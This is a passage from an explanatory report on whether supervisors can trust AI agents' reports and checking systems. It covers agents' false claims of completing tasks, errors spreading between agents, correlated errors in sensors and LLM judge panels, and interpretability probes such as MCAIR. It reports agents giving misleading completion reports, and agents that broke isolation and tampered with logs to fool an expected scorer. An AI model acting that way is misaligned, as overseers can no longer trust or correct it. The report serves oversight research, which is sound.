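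An agent that reads 60 of 100 files and reports reading 60 has failed at the task but described its work accurately. Conversely, in one of the τ²-bench conversations, GPT-5.5 succeeded even though both of its mid-task reports were wrong. So a team that tracks only how often its agents succeed doesn't learn how far it can trust their reports.

Calling a false report a lie would require evidence that the agent internally represented the claim as false and made it to mislead. None of the three main studies included such evidence. Wang and colleagues compared tags with the state of a simulated environment, while Smyth and colleagues and Yang and colleagues compared reports with logs. Some of the results would be odd if the agents were deliberately deceptive, since most of the wrong mid-task tags understated the agent's progress. Finding out whether a model internally registers that its report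 is wrong requires looking inside the model.

Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations based on training but tested neither. If the people or programs that grade an agent see only its final report, they may reward a convincing account of work that never happened. Alternatively, the tasks in training may have been so easy that agents always did what they claimed. Training would then never have exposed a gap between agents' work and their claims, and the gap would appear only on longer tasks.

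OpenAI has given the first explanation for false claims by o3, one of its earlier models. It reported reducing such claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. Nobody knows how these models would have behaved without the training, so this result doesn't show that it was useless.

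One incident comes closer to deliberate deception. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to an investigation by the research organisation METR, cited by Smyth and colleagues, the agents expected a scorer to inspect the logs of their work and tested ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs showed clear evidence of faked actions. OverclaimBench and FaithDetector both assume the log is accurate, so neither would work properly on a log the agent had altered.

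### When another agent reads the report

Suppose one agent repairs a fault on a website and a second agent deals with the customer who complained about it.

| | What the agent did | What it reported | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | Uploaded the fix, but the old version is still running | "The fix is live" | Complete |
| Second agent | Closed the complaint and told the customer that the fix was live | "Customer informed, complaint closed" | Complete |

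The dashboard shows both tasks complete, but the website is still broken, and the complaint that might have alerted somebody is now closed. The second agent's report accurately describes its own actions. Checking it against the agent's log would reveal no error, because the log contains the first agent's report as evidence that the fix was live. The two green entries share a common-source error, although they appear independent.

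Long tasks create the same situation even for a single agent. When an agent resumes work in a new session, it relies on notes from the earlier one. If the notes list a test as passed, the agent may never run it again.

Smyth and colleagues examined a simple version of this with 1,200 more reviews. Six models either had to pass substantial parts of the work to helper agents or had to do everything themselves. With helpers, the average share of files covered rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. The share of all reviews with misleading reports fell from 46% to 30.5%, simply because fewer reviews were incomplete.

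But when a review with helpers was incomplete, the report was less likely to say so. Only 12 of 195 such reports admitted the gap, compared with 66 of 342 from agents working alone, so the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The increase came from the Claude models, since the GPT models rarely admitted gaps in either setting. One possible reason is that the lead agent relies on its helpers' summaries and doesn't know what they skipped. The experiment didn't test this, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on helpers' claims without verifying them.

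A false statement can also change what other agents do. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) describes an experiment in which simulated actors received the same false statement under different trust settings. Actors set to trust the source tried to act on the statement about nine hundred times per run, while those set to distrust the source never tried. The simulated world kept its own record and rejected all 5,455 attempts, so the falsehood never became part of the accepted history. A complaints system that accepts whatever status an agent enters lacks this protection.

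Agents can also strengthen a false belief by repeating it to each other. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) examines a case from the 2026 incidents in which agents believed that a scorer would read the record of their work. No scorer was reading it. The agents had found the claim in a document, one asserted it, and another agreed. They built their plans around it, though none of them had observed such a check.

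In software projects, agents often report their work in a short announcement that something has passed. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) re-checked ten fixes that agents had announced in a live system and reported that 40% of code-level entries could not be verified. Ten is a very small sample, and an unverifiable fix may still work. But another agent could read the announcement, assume that a safeguard is active and skip its own precautions.

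The next agent could judge each claim better if it also received the basis for it. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tracks a claim's content separately from its source, its evidence and the route it took, because a sentence can pass through several agents unchanged while the information about its support gets lost. In the website example, the second agent would then receive "the fix is live" together with the version number from the health check, and could see that the number belonged to the old version.

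## When does agreement between sources confirm a display?

In the website example, the two green entries agreed because the second agent had relied on the first. Supervisors often check a display by looking for another source that matches it. A match should reassure them less when the sources are likely to be wrong in the same way.

### Ten thermometers in a cold store

Suppose ten thermometers hang in a cold store, and each is typically off by about 1°C, so its error has a variance of 1. If the errors are independent, some thermometers read high and others low, and much of the error cancels out in the average. The variance of the average is then 1/10 = 0.1, so the average is typically off by about 0.3°C (the square root of 0.1).

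Now suppose a technician calibrated all ten against the same reference thermometer, and the reference's own error accounts for half the variance in each reading. Averaging can't remove that half because it is identical in every reading. The correlation between any two thermometers' errors, written ρ, is 0.5. For n readings with the same variance and the same correlation between each pair:

- variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

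This comes from adding up the errors. The variance of their sum contains n terms of σ², one for each reading, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the formula. For the ten thermometers:

- 1 × [0.5 + (1 − 0.5)/10] = 0.55

The average is therefore typically off by 0.74°C, and the ten thermometers provide only as much information as 1/0.55, or about 1.8, independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, since even a thousand would provide slightly less information than two independent ones.

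| Correlation between errors | Ten readings are worth | No number of readings is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 independent readings | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The position alarm on the *Royal Majesty* belongs in the bottom row, because the receiver and the autopilot both left out the same drift.

Staff can't detect the shared error by comparing the thermometers with each other, because it moves all ten readings up or down together. Only the unshared half of the error makes the readings differ, so the variance among them is about 0.5. Someone who uses the standard formula for independent readings will divide that by ten, take the square root, and conclude that the average is typically off by 0.22°C, when the real figure is more than three times as large.

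Calibration is only one way for errors to become correlated. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also lists sources that reuse the same map or starting assumption, and sources that already contain measurements from one another. Even sources that have never exchanged data can share an error. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) explains how this happens with two trackers following the same vehicle. Between measurements, both predict its movement with the same model. If the vehicle turns unexpectedly, both predictions are wrong in the same direction, even if the trackers use separate sensors.

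### A station that receives its own estimate

Sharing estimates across a network can quickly make them correlated. Suppose two coastal stations measure how far an anchored boat is from the harbour. Station A gets 10 km and station B gets 12 km. Their errors are independent, and each has a variance of 1 km² (a typical error of 1 km).

To combine independent estimates, engineers use precision, which is one divided by the variance. They add the precisions and weight each estimate by its own precision. When A sends its estimate to B, B calculates:

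- precision = 1 + 1 = 2, so the variance is 0.5
- estimate = (1 × 10 + 1 × 12)/2 = 11 km

That is correct. B then sends the result back to A, which treats it as a new, independent measurement:

- precision = 1 + 2 = 3, so the variance is 0.33
- estimate = (1 × 10 + 2 × 11)/3 = 10.67 km

A has counted its own reading twice, since 10.67 is the average of 10, 10 and 12. Nobody has measured the boat again, yet A now reports more precision than the two readings support. Its estimate is slightly worse than B's, with a real variance of 0.56 compared with 0.5.

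If the stations keep sending their latest estimates back and forth, the claimed error keeps shrinking.

| Message | Receiving station | New estimate | Claimed typical error | Real typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 11.00 km | 0.71 km | 0.71 km |
| 2 | A | 10.67 km | 0.58 km | 0.75 km |
| 3 | B | 10.80 km | 0.45 km | 0.72 km |
| 4 | A | 10.75 km | 0.35 km | 0.73 km |
| 10 | A | 10.76 km | 0.08 km | 0.73 km |

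After ten messages, station A reports a precision that would require 144 independent readings, although only two exist. The stations' estimates are within a metre of each other, so anyone comparing their displays would see close agreement.

Engineers call this double counting, rumour propagation or data incest, the term used in Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues' *Decentralized Data Fusion*. *State Estimation* (2026) calls the back-and-forth version "circular reasoning".

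A station that overstates its precision also adjusts too little to new readings. Suppose A now takes a fresh reading of 13 km. With its claimed precision of 144, it moves its estimate by about 15 metres. With the correct estimate of 11 km and the correct precision of 2, it would have moved by about 670 metres. A simulation in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* shows the same effect on a road. A car and a truck track a van approaching a junction and exchange their estimates as if these were independent. The fused estimate is fairly accurate at first, but its claimed precision becomes too high, and when the van turns, the estimate overshoots the turn.

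In the two-station case there is a simple cure. A remembers what it sent and subtracts it from B's reply:

- precision = 2 − 1 = 1
- estimate = (2 × 11 − 1 × 10)/1 = 12 km

This recovers B's original reading, which A can safely combine with its own. In *Distributed Multi-Sensor Fusion*, Julier describes how to extend the method to larger networks, as long as only one path connects any two stations. However, one broken link then splits the network, and any change to its layout means recalculating what each pair of stations has in common. Broadcasting every raw measurement to every station also avoids the problem, but it takes a great deal of bandwidth and needs all the links to work.

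Most networks have loops, so one station's information can reach another by several routes. If A's estimate reaches C both directly and through B, C can't determine how much of B's message came from A. Julier reports that in a network of arbitrary shape, no method that uses only local information can both be optimal and avoid understating its uncertainty.

### Covariance intersection and its cost

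Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann's answer was to give up optimality. Their method, covariance intersection, combines two estimates without knowing how far their errors are correlated. It gives them weights that add up to one:

- combined precision = ω × precision of A + (1 − ω) × precision of B

The software usually chooses ω, a number between 0 and 1, to minimize the combined variance. Each estimate counts towards the combined value in proportion to its weighted precision.

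Suppose both estimates contain the same piece of information, with precision G. Simple addition counts it twice and gives 2G. Covariance intersection counts it only once, because ωG + (1 − ω)G = G. But it also gives less than full weight to information that only one station has, so it loses precision.

In the boat example, both stations start with a variance of 1, so the combined variance is 1 for any ω. If ω is ½, B gets the correct estimate of 11 km but has to report a typical error of 1 km, the same as for a single reading, when the real error from two independent readings is 0.71 km. But the stations can exchange any number of messages without overstating their precision. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) attributes the lost precision to not knowing the correlation, and points out that this makes the correlation worth measuring.

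When the estimate is a single number and one station is more precise, covariance intersection keeps the better estimate and discards the other. It is more useful when each station is more precise in a different direction. Suppose A locates the boat well from north to south (variance 1) but poorly from east to west (variance 9), and B does the reverse. Covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in each direction. That is twice the 0.9 that combining the estimates would give if their errors were known to be independent, but much less than 9.

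Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no method can guarantee a tighter bound than covariance intersection for two estimates when nothing is known about their correlation. With three or more estimates, a better method may exist. In practice, people often know something about the correlation. Noack, Sijs and colleagues argue in *Decentralized Data Fusion with Inverse Covariance Intersection* that covariance intersection is often too cautious because the extreme correlations it guards against rarely occur, and they propose a less conservative alternative.

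The guarantee holds only if each source does not understate its own uncertainty. If a GPS receiver reports a calculated position as an accurate satellite fix, covariance intersection cannot detect the error. Given two single-number estimates, it keeps the one with the smaller reported variance, which may well be the wrong one.

### Meters that have to add up

Sources don't have to measure the same thing to check each other. Electricity flowing into a substation has to leave it again, so a meter on one line says something about the others. Grid operators use this in state estimation, the technique behind the program that the regional coordinator was struggling with during the 2003 blackout. The program starts from the model:

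- z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings and x is the unknown state of the grid, such as the voltage at each point. H describes what each meter would read for any given state if it had no error, and e is the list of meter errors. The program looks for the state that fits all the readings best. In the least-squares method, that is the state with the smallest sum of squared differences between the actual readings and the readings the model predicts, with more weight on the more precise meters. Writing R for the table of error variances, the solution is:

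- x̂ = (HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹HᵀR⁻¹z

What remains is the residual, the difference between each reading and the value that the fitted model gives for it:

- r = z − Hx̂

A broken sensor or a communication fault can produce a reading that is far off, which should leave a large residual. *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) describes the usual test. The program divides each residual by the size it would typically have if the meters were working normally. If the largest result exceeds a set threshold, the program removes the reading that produced it, refits the model and repeats the test until no result exceeds the threshold.

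A water pipe shows what this test can and can't find. Suppose 100 litres a second flow into a pipe that splits into two branches, 60 through branch A and 40 through branch B. Meters measure the inflow and the flow through branch A, and the software calculates branch B by subtraction. The meter on A then develops a fault and reads 70.

| Situation | Inflow | Branch A | Branch B | A + B − inflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
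| Everything works | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Meter A reads 10 too high, B calculated | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Meter A reads 10 too high, B metered | 100 | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| All three meters read 10% too high | 110 | 66 | 44 | 0 |

In the second row, the display shows three figures that balance perfectly, even though two of them are wrong. They would balance whatever the meters read, because the software calculated the third figure to make them balance.

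Least squares doesn't help here, because there are two unknowns, the flows in A and B, and only two readings. The program can set A to 70 and B to 30 and match both readings exactly, so both residuals are zero. The same happens in a larger network whenever a reading has no redundancy, meaning that part of the state can't be worked out without it. The program can adjust that part of the state to fit the reading without making any other reading fit worse, so the residual is always zero, even if the reading is absurd. An operator who takes small residuals as a sign of good meters will trust this meter most, even though its reading can't be checked against the others.

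The software would hide a leak in the same way. If ten litres a second escaped before the split, it would add them to its figure for branch B. The shop's stock record had the same flaw, because it was accurate only if every jar that left the shop went through the till.

With a real meter on branch B, there are three readings for two unknowns, and the readings no longer balance. If the meters are equally precise, least squares spreads the discrepancy of 10 equally over them, so each has a residual of 3.3. The operator can tell that something is wrong but not which meter is at fault. The rest of meter A's error has gone into the estimate, which now puts the flow in A at 66.7, so a gross error can leave only a small residual. *Cross-Layered Distributed Data-driven Framework For Enhanced Smart Grid Cyber-Physical Security* (2021) splits every error in this way, into a detectable part (the residual)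 and an undetectable part.

A second meter on branch A, reading 60, makes it possible to find the fault. The last column is based on a typical error of 1 litre a second for each meter.

| Meter | Reading | Fitted value | Residual | Size relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow | 100 | 102 | −2 | 3.2 |
| Branch A, faulty | 70 | 64 | +6 | 7.7 |
| Branch A, new | 60 | 64 | −4 | 5.2 |
| Branch B | 40 | 38 | +2 | 3.2 |

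If the threshold is three, all four readings look suspicious at first. This is why the program removes only the worst one before trying again. Once the faulty meter's reading is gone, the other three balance exactly.

More meters don't help if their errors fit the model. Suppose the software converts the signals from all the meters into litres with the same wrong factor, so that every reading is 10% too high. The readings are then 110, 66 and 44, which balance, and adding a fourth or fifth meter would only add another reading that fits. In the notation of the model, the errors have the form e = Hc, where c is some change in the state. The readings then become:

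- z = Hx + Hc = H(x + c)

Error-free meters would give exactly these readings if the true state were x + c. The program therefore finds that state, and every residual is zero, so checking the residuals against a threshold, however strict, cannot distinguish the two situations.

The test also assumes that the meters' errors are independent, as the simple formula for the thermometers did. And it compares the readings with a model that may be wrong. If the pipe has a leak, the inflow won't match the outflows even when all three meters are accurate, and the program may report a working meter as faulty.

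### Language models that make the same mistakes

Companies and researchers increasingly use language models to judge the work of other language models, because there is too much of it for people to read. Some take the majority verdict from a panel of models. Judges from different companies may seem independent.

Language models make too many of the same mistakes for their agreement to count as independent confirmation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one collection, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. In the other, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random guessing is a low baseline,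 since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would probably pick them too. But agreement is still less informative when models tend to choose the same wrong answers, whatever the cause.

Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

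Kim and colleagues also studied using one model, the judge, as the answer key for another. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and the judge gets those and ten more right. Both are wrong on the other 20, and they give the same wrong answer to 12 of them. The judge marks those 12 as correct, so the model appears to score 82%. In the data, judges inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, especially related models. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves.

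In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The researchers measured similarity as agreement between two models' answers beyond what their accuracy alone would produce, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions anyway. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers.

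All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the link remained after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. That doesn't prove that similarity causes the favouritism. Testing this would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it worse, and nobody has a good way to do that yet. In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes.

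### How much a panel of judges is worth

The thermometer formula also gives a rough estimate of how many independent judges would produce an average as precise as a panel's. That number is n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ], the reciprocal of the part of the formula in square brackets.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391:

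- 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the items, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong on the same item. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with about 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, against 71.8% for its best member, and on two other sets of questions the best member did better than the panel. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost because the judges' errors were correlated.

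The correct answer in these tests was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "mistakes" may be reasonable minority readings. However, the pattern also appeared when judges chose the better of two responses. In that test, nine judges provided about as much evidence as two independent ones.

Most of these models are now old, but newer ones do not seem to have fewer errors in common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. The models picked the better of two responses about 92% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. These averages imply that when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time,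 compared with 8% if their errors were independent. A second judge from another company would therefore catch only about two in five of the first judge's mistakes.

Mixing strong and weak judges made their errors more independent. The errors of a leading model and a small open-weight model (one anyone can download and run) had a correlation of only 0.07. A panel of six leading models was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small models raised this to 3.8. But this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the trio of GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Adding judges for their independence therefore helps only if they are accurate enough.

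Ignoring the correlation can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. In one comparison, Hossain and colleagues had ten judges vote on 100 pairs of responses and repeated the analysis on thousands of overlapping samples. A test that treated the 1,000 votes as independent found a statistically significant difference in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% for a test that treated each pair as one observation. For some other kinds of question, the two tests almost always agreed.

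These studies mostly asked judges for opinions about answers. A detector like FaithDetector has a log to compare with the agent's report, so its errors may overlap less with the agent's, but nobody has yet measured whether they do. If both models misread the same line of the log, the detector will approve the agent's false claim.

An average correlation can also hide the shared errors that matter most. Suppose six of eleven judges prefer long answers, even when those answers are wrong, and the other five don't. The six will outvote the five whenever the longer answer is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in one group like this, the average correlation can fall while the majority verdict becomes less reliable.

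## Can looking inside a model show that its report is wrong?

A language model that judges an agent's work usually reads the same text as everyone else, so it can repeat the agent's mistake. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, instead look for evidence in the numbers the model computes as it works.

To judge what evidence from inside a model can show, we need to distinguish the underlying state, what the model represents internally, and what it reports. For example, if an agent reports that a website repair is live, the repair may not be live, and the model may or may not internally represent it as live.

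| Is the repair live? | Does the model represent it as live? | The report is | Do representation and report match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True and honest | Yes |
| No | No | False and dishonest | No |
| No | Yes | False but honest | Yes |
| Yes | No | True but dishonest | No |

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy. It estimates a model's belief by asking a neutral question, then measures honesty by comparing that belief with what the model states under pressure, and accuracy by comparing it with ground truth. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that honesty has no workable definition when researchers can't tell what a model judges to be true.

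Interpretability can help with the comparison in the last column, but it can't fill in the first column, because a model computes its internal numbers from its input. If the website crashes after the agent's last check, the input stays the same, so the internal numbers and any score based on them stay the same too.

Training a model to give true answers is not the same as training it to report its beliefs. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that the true answer is not always the honest one, since a model may believe something false. Developers can't see a model's beliefs, so they can't directly reward it for reporting them, even when they can check its answers against the world.

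### From hidden states to a risk score

In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that estimates the risk that an agent will falsely report completing its task. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every word or part of a word. A probe is a small statistical model that learns to predict something from hidden states.

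At each step of a task, the model receives the instruction and a record of the work so far. Before the model writes its next message, MCAIR takes the hidden state at the end of this input from one chosen layer. For Qwen3-14B, one of the models tested, this hidden state consists of 5,120 numbers.

The monitor then combines three parts:

- the state from the first step, when the model has just read the task
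- an average of up to three states shortly before the end, with more weight on later ones
- the state from the final step, just before the model writes its report

With three intermediate steps, their weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. MCAIR places the three parts end to end, which gives 15,360 numbers for Qwen3-14B, and a standard compression method reduces these to 256 or fewer. A logistic regression multiplies each remaining number by a learned weight and adds the results and a constant to get a score, s. It then turns the score into a probability:

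- risk = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

A score of 0 means a risk of 50%, a score of 2 means 88%, and a score of −2 means 12%. While the agent is still working, the monitor uses the current step in place of the final one, so it can update the risk at every step.

The probe learns its weights from examples with known answers. Xu and colleagues collected 3,210 episodes (complete runs of a task) from three open models, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B. Some tasks were impossible, for example because the program for reading a file was broken or the document to download didn't exist. In 940 episodes the agent falsely claimed or implied success, in 839 it admitted the problem, and in 1,431 it completed a solvable task. Annotators judged only what each report claimed. The researchers knew which tasks were impossible because they had built them that way, so the ground truth came from outside the model.

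Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, served as judges for comparison with the probe. On average, the probe had an AUC of 0.922, against 0.836 for the best judge. Its F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of false reports caught, was also 0.059 higher.

### What the probe may have learned

Every false report in the dataset came from an impossible task. A detector that flagged every impossible task, whatever the agent reported, would reach an F1 of about 0.69 and an AUC of about 0.82, not far below the best judge. The probe did better than such a detector, so it must also have separated some false reports from honest admissions of failure. If the test episodes had the same mix as the full dataset, the probe's results imply an AUC of at least 0.75 to 0.83 for that distinction, depending on the model.

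If a probe outperforms a language-model judge, that also doesn't show that hidden states contain information the text lacks. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, simple detectors based on weighted word counts reached AUCs of 0.83 and 0.95 on two sets of agent runs, while no judge exceeded 0.65. Xu and colleagues didn't compare their probe with such a detector.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, made a similar comparison for wrong answers. They built a strong detector from information available in the model's output, then added hidden states. This raised the AUC by only about 0.004 for open-ended answers and 0.039 for multiple-choice ones.

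A probe can work without the agent's own hidden states. For *AgentDecept* (2026), researchers fed the logs of Gemini agents into another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's states. The probe for falsified claims reached an AUC of 0.979. It may be a useful alarm, but it can't show what Gemini represented. It also caught only 56.8% of cases when the researchers allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when they allowed 1%.

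Between 22% and 27% of MCAIR's flags were false alarms, in a dataset where 29% of reports were false. That share will be larger where false reports are rarer. At the error rates for Gemma3-12B, about seven in ten flags would be false alarms if only 5% of reports were false.

The probe also didn't always work on new kinds of task. When Xu and colleagues left all the web-research tasks out of its training, its AUC on those tasks for Qwen3-8B was 0.498, no better than guessing. A few labelled examples of each kind raised the AUC to 0.842. But a probe trained without PDF-reading tasks still scored 0.902 on them.

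### Asking the agent to check itself

When the risk exceeds 50%, MCAIR prompts the agent to stop and check whether it really obtained the evidence it needs. It does the same before returning a final report. Xu and colleagues tried this on the two smaller models, with three sets of instructions. The average share of false reports fell from about 57% to 16%. The paper reports this drop of 40.6 percentage points as a "40.6%" reduction.

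Some of that improvement doesn't require a probe. Telling Qwen3-8B to report its limitations truthfully, instead of urging it not to give up, cut false reports from 80.9% to 33.1%. Adding MCAIR cut them further, to 9.8%. But the comparison didn't include agents that received the same requests to check themselves at fixed times, so it is unclear how much the probe contributed. The correction test also used only impossible tasks, so it doesn't show how often a false alarm would make an agent deny having completed work that it had completed.

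In one run, the user asked for a summary of the proceedings of a 2033 physics conference. The agent could not obtain the proceedings, but its draft report said that it had saved a summary. After two rounds of correction, the report said that the agent had not accessed the document or saved anything. The probe's risk estimate was still 77%, and correction ended only because it had reached the two-round limit. In another run, the agent saved a different document under the requested name and still reported success after repeated alerts.

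All three models are small by current standards, and all the agents used the same framework. Xu and colleagues didn't test agents trained to evade the monitor. Each model needs its own probe, and customers who use a closed model over the internet normally can't see its hidden states.

### When the model's own picture is wrong

The probe missed one false report, rating its risk at only 0.04%. The task was to find the last ingredient of an "Alchemist's Stone" in a presentation, but the presentation contained random text. The agent answered "Philosopher's Stone" without mentioning the problem.

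One case can't show why the probe failed, but the answer looks like it came from a familiar association, and such errors are hard to detect from hidden states. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, asked two small open models factual questions and divided their wrong answers into those based on familiar associations and those that were guesses. For example, a model might name Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two often appear together in its training data, or guess a city for Brenda Johnston because it has no information about her.

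To separate these cases, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the answer and measured how much the model's output changed. A large change meant that the wrong answer depended on something the model had learned about that person. In Llama-3-8B, one of the models tested, existing detection methods separated the guesses from correct answers with AUCs of about 0.86 to 0.93. For errors based on learned associations, the AUCs were only 0.48 to 0.69.

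Cheang and colleagues conclude that the hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling an association, even if that association is false. Errors from false associations made up 14% of answers about the most popular group of subjects and 1% for the least popular, so users who ask about well-known people may get more of the errors that are hardest for probes to detect.

### Which inputs did the prediction rely on?

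Feature attribution, another way to examine a model, scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. For the sepsis software described earlier, it might show that most of a warning came from the doctor's order for a blood culture. Staff who knew why doctors order blood cultures could then see that the warning largely repeated their own suspicion. The scores wouldn't show whether the patient had sepsis, though.

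Attribution also can't reveal what is missing from the data. In the coffee shop, it would correctly trace the forecast of zero demand to ten days without sales, but it wouldn't show that the shelf was empty.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether such methods expose a model that relies on an irrelevant cue. They added a hospital tag to X-rays of children's hands in one age group and trained a model to estimate bone age, so the model learned to use the tag. Attribution maps highlighted the tag on X-rays that had it, but gave no clear sign of a fault on X-rays without it. The maps also tended to highlight the tag for a model that didn't rely on it, and none of the methods reliably exposed a model that relied on a blurred background.

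The researchers then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend various dog-breed classifiers. Among people who hadn't been warned about irrelevant cues, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation and 4 without an explanation. Explanations made these people slightly more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the classifier. Among those who had been warned, only people using a method that tests for a named concept, such as stripes, rejected it.

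That study covered only image models and a few methods. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) was more hopeful, concluding that some explanations may detect unknown cues. It also noted that researchers had no agreed way to compare explanations.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

A person can see all of a simple model and still miss its mistake. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula.

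The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula corrected this prediction less than people who didn't. The gap almost disappeared in the fourth experiment when people saw a note that the apartment was unusual. This suggests that the formula distracted people from the odd mix of bedrooms and bathrooms, which was already on their screens.

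Language models now produce explanations in ordinary prose. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed 125 people AI answers to science and maths problems too hard for them to check. Half the answers were wrong. The percentages of wrong answers that people accepted can be calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
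|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full written reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing the full reasoning made people accept many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones, but it didn't help them reject the wrong ones. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that written reasoning persuades people without informing them. Showing arguments on both sides may have helped people reject wrong answers, as their acceptance rate fell from 53% to 47%. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop amounts to roughly six judgements.

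People also read explanations less critically when they already agree with the answer, according to *Critical or Compliant?* (2025). Missing steps were the hardest flaws to spot, and people who overlooked a flaw trusted the model almost as much as if the reasoning had been sound.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people checking factual claims reported using the AI's explanations more often when the AI was right (55.5%) than when it was wrong (48.1%). They also had the evidence, so they could compare the explanations with it, and some said they had found errors where the two didn't match.

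### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to a person thinking out loud. The steps are easier to read than hidden states, and the model uses them as input for its later work. But they are text that the model produces, so they may not match the internal process behind the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful when it matches that process.

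Researchers can test faithfulness by interfering with the model's reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it. If the answer stays the same after someone inserts a serious mistake into a step, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.

Another test is to put a hint in the question and see whether the model mentions it. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, did this in over 9,000 test cases with 11 models. The models almost never mentioned the hints on their own but admitted noticing them when asked. Telling them that someone was watching didn't help. Requiring them to report hints did, but they then also answered less accurately and reported hints that didn't exist, so their admissions aren't fully reliable either. Hints about what the user preferred influenced answers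 most and appeared least often in the reasoning.

Models trained to reason at length seem to produce reasoning that is generally more faithful than that of other models, but still not entirely faithful (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, 2025).

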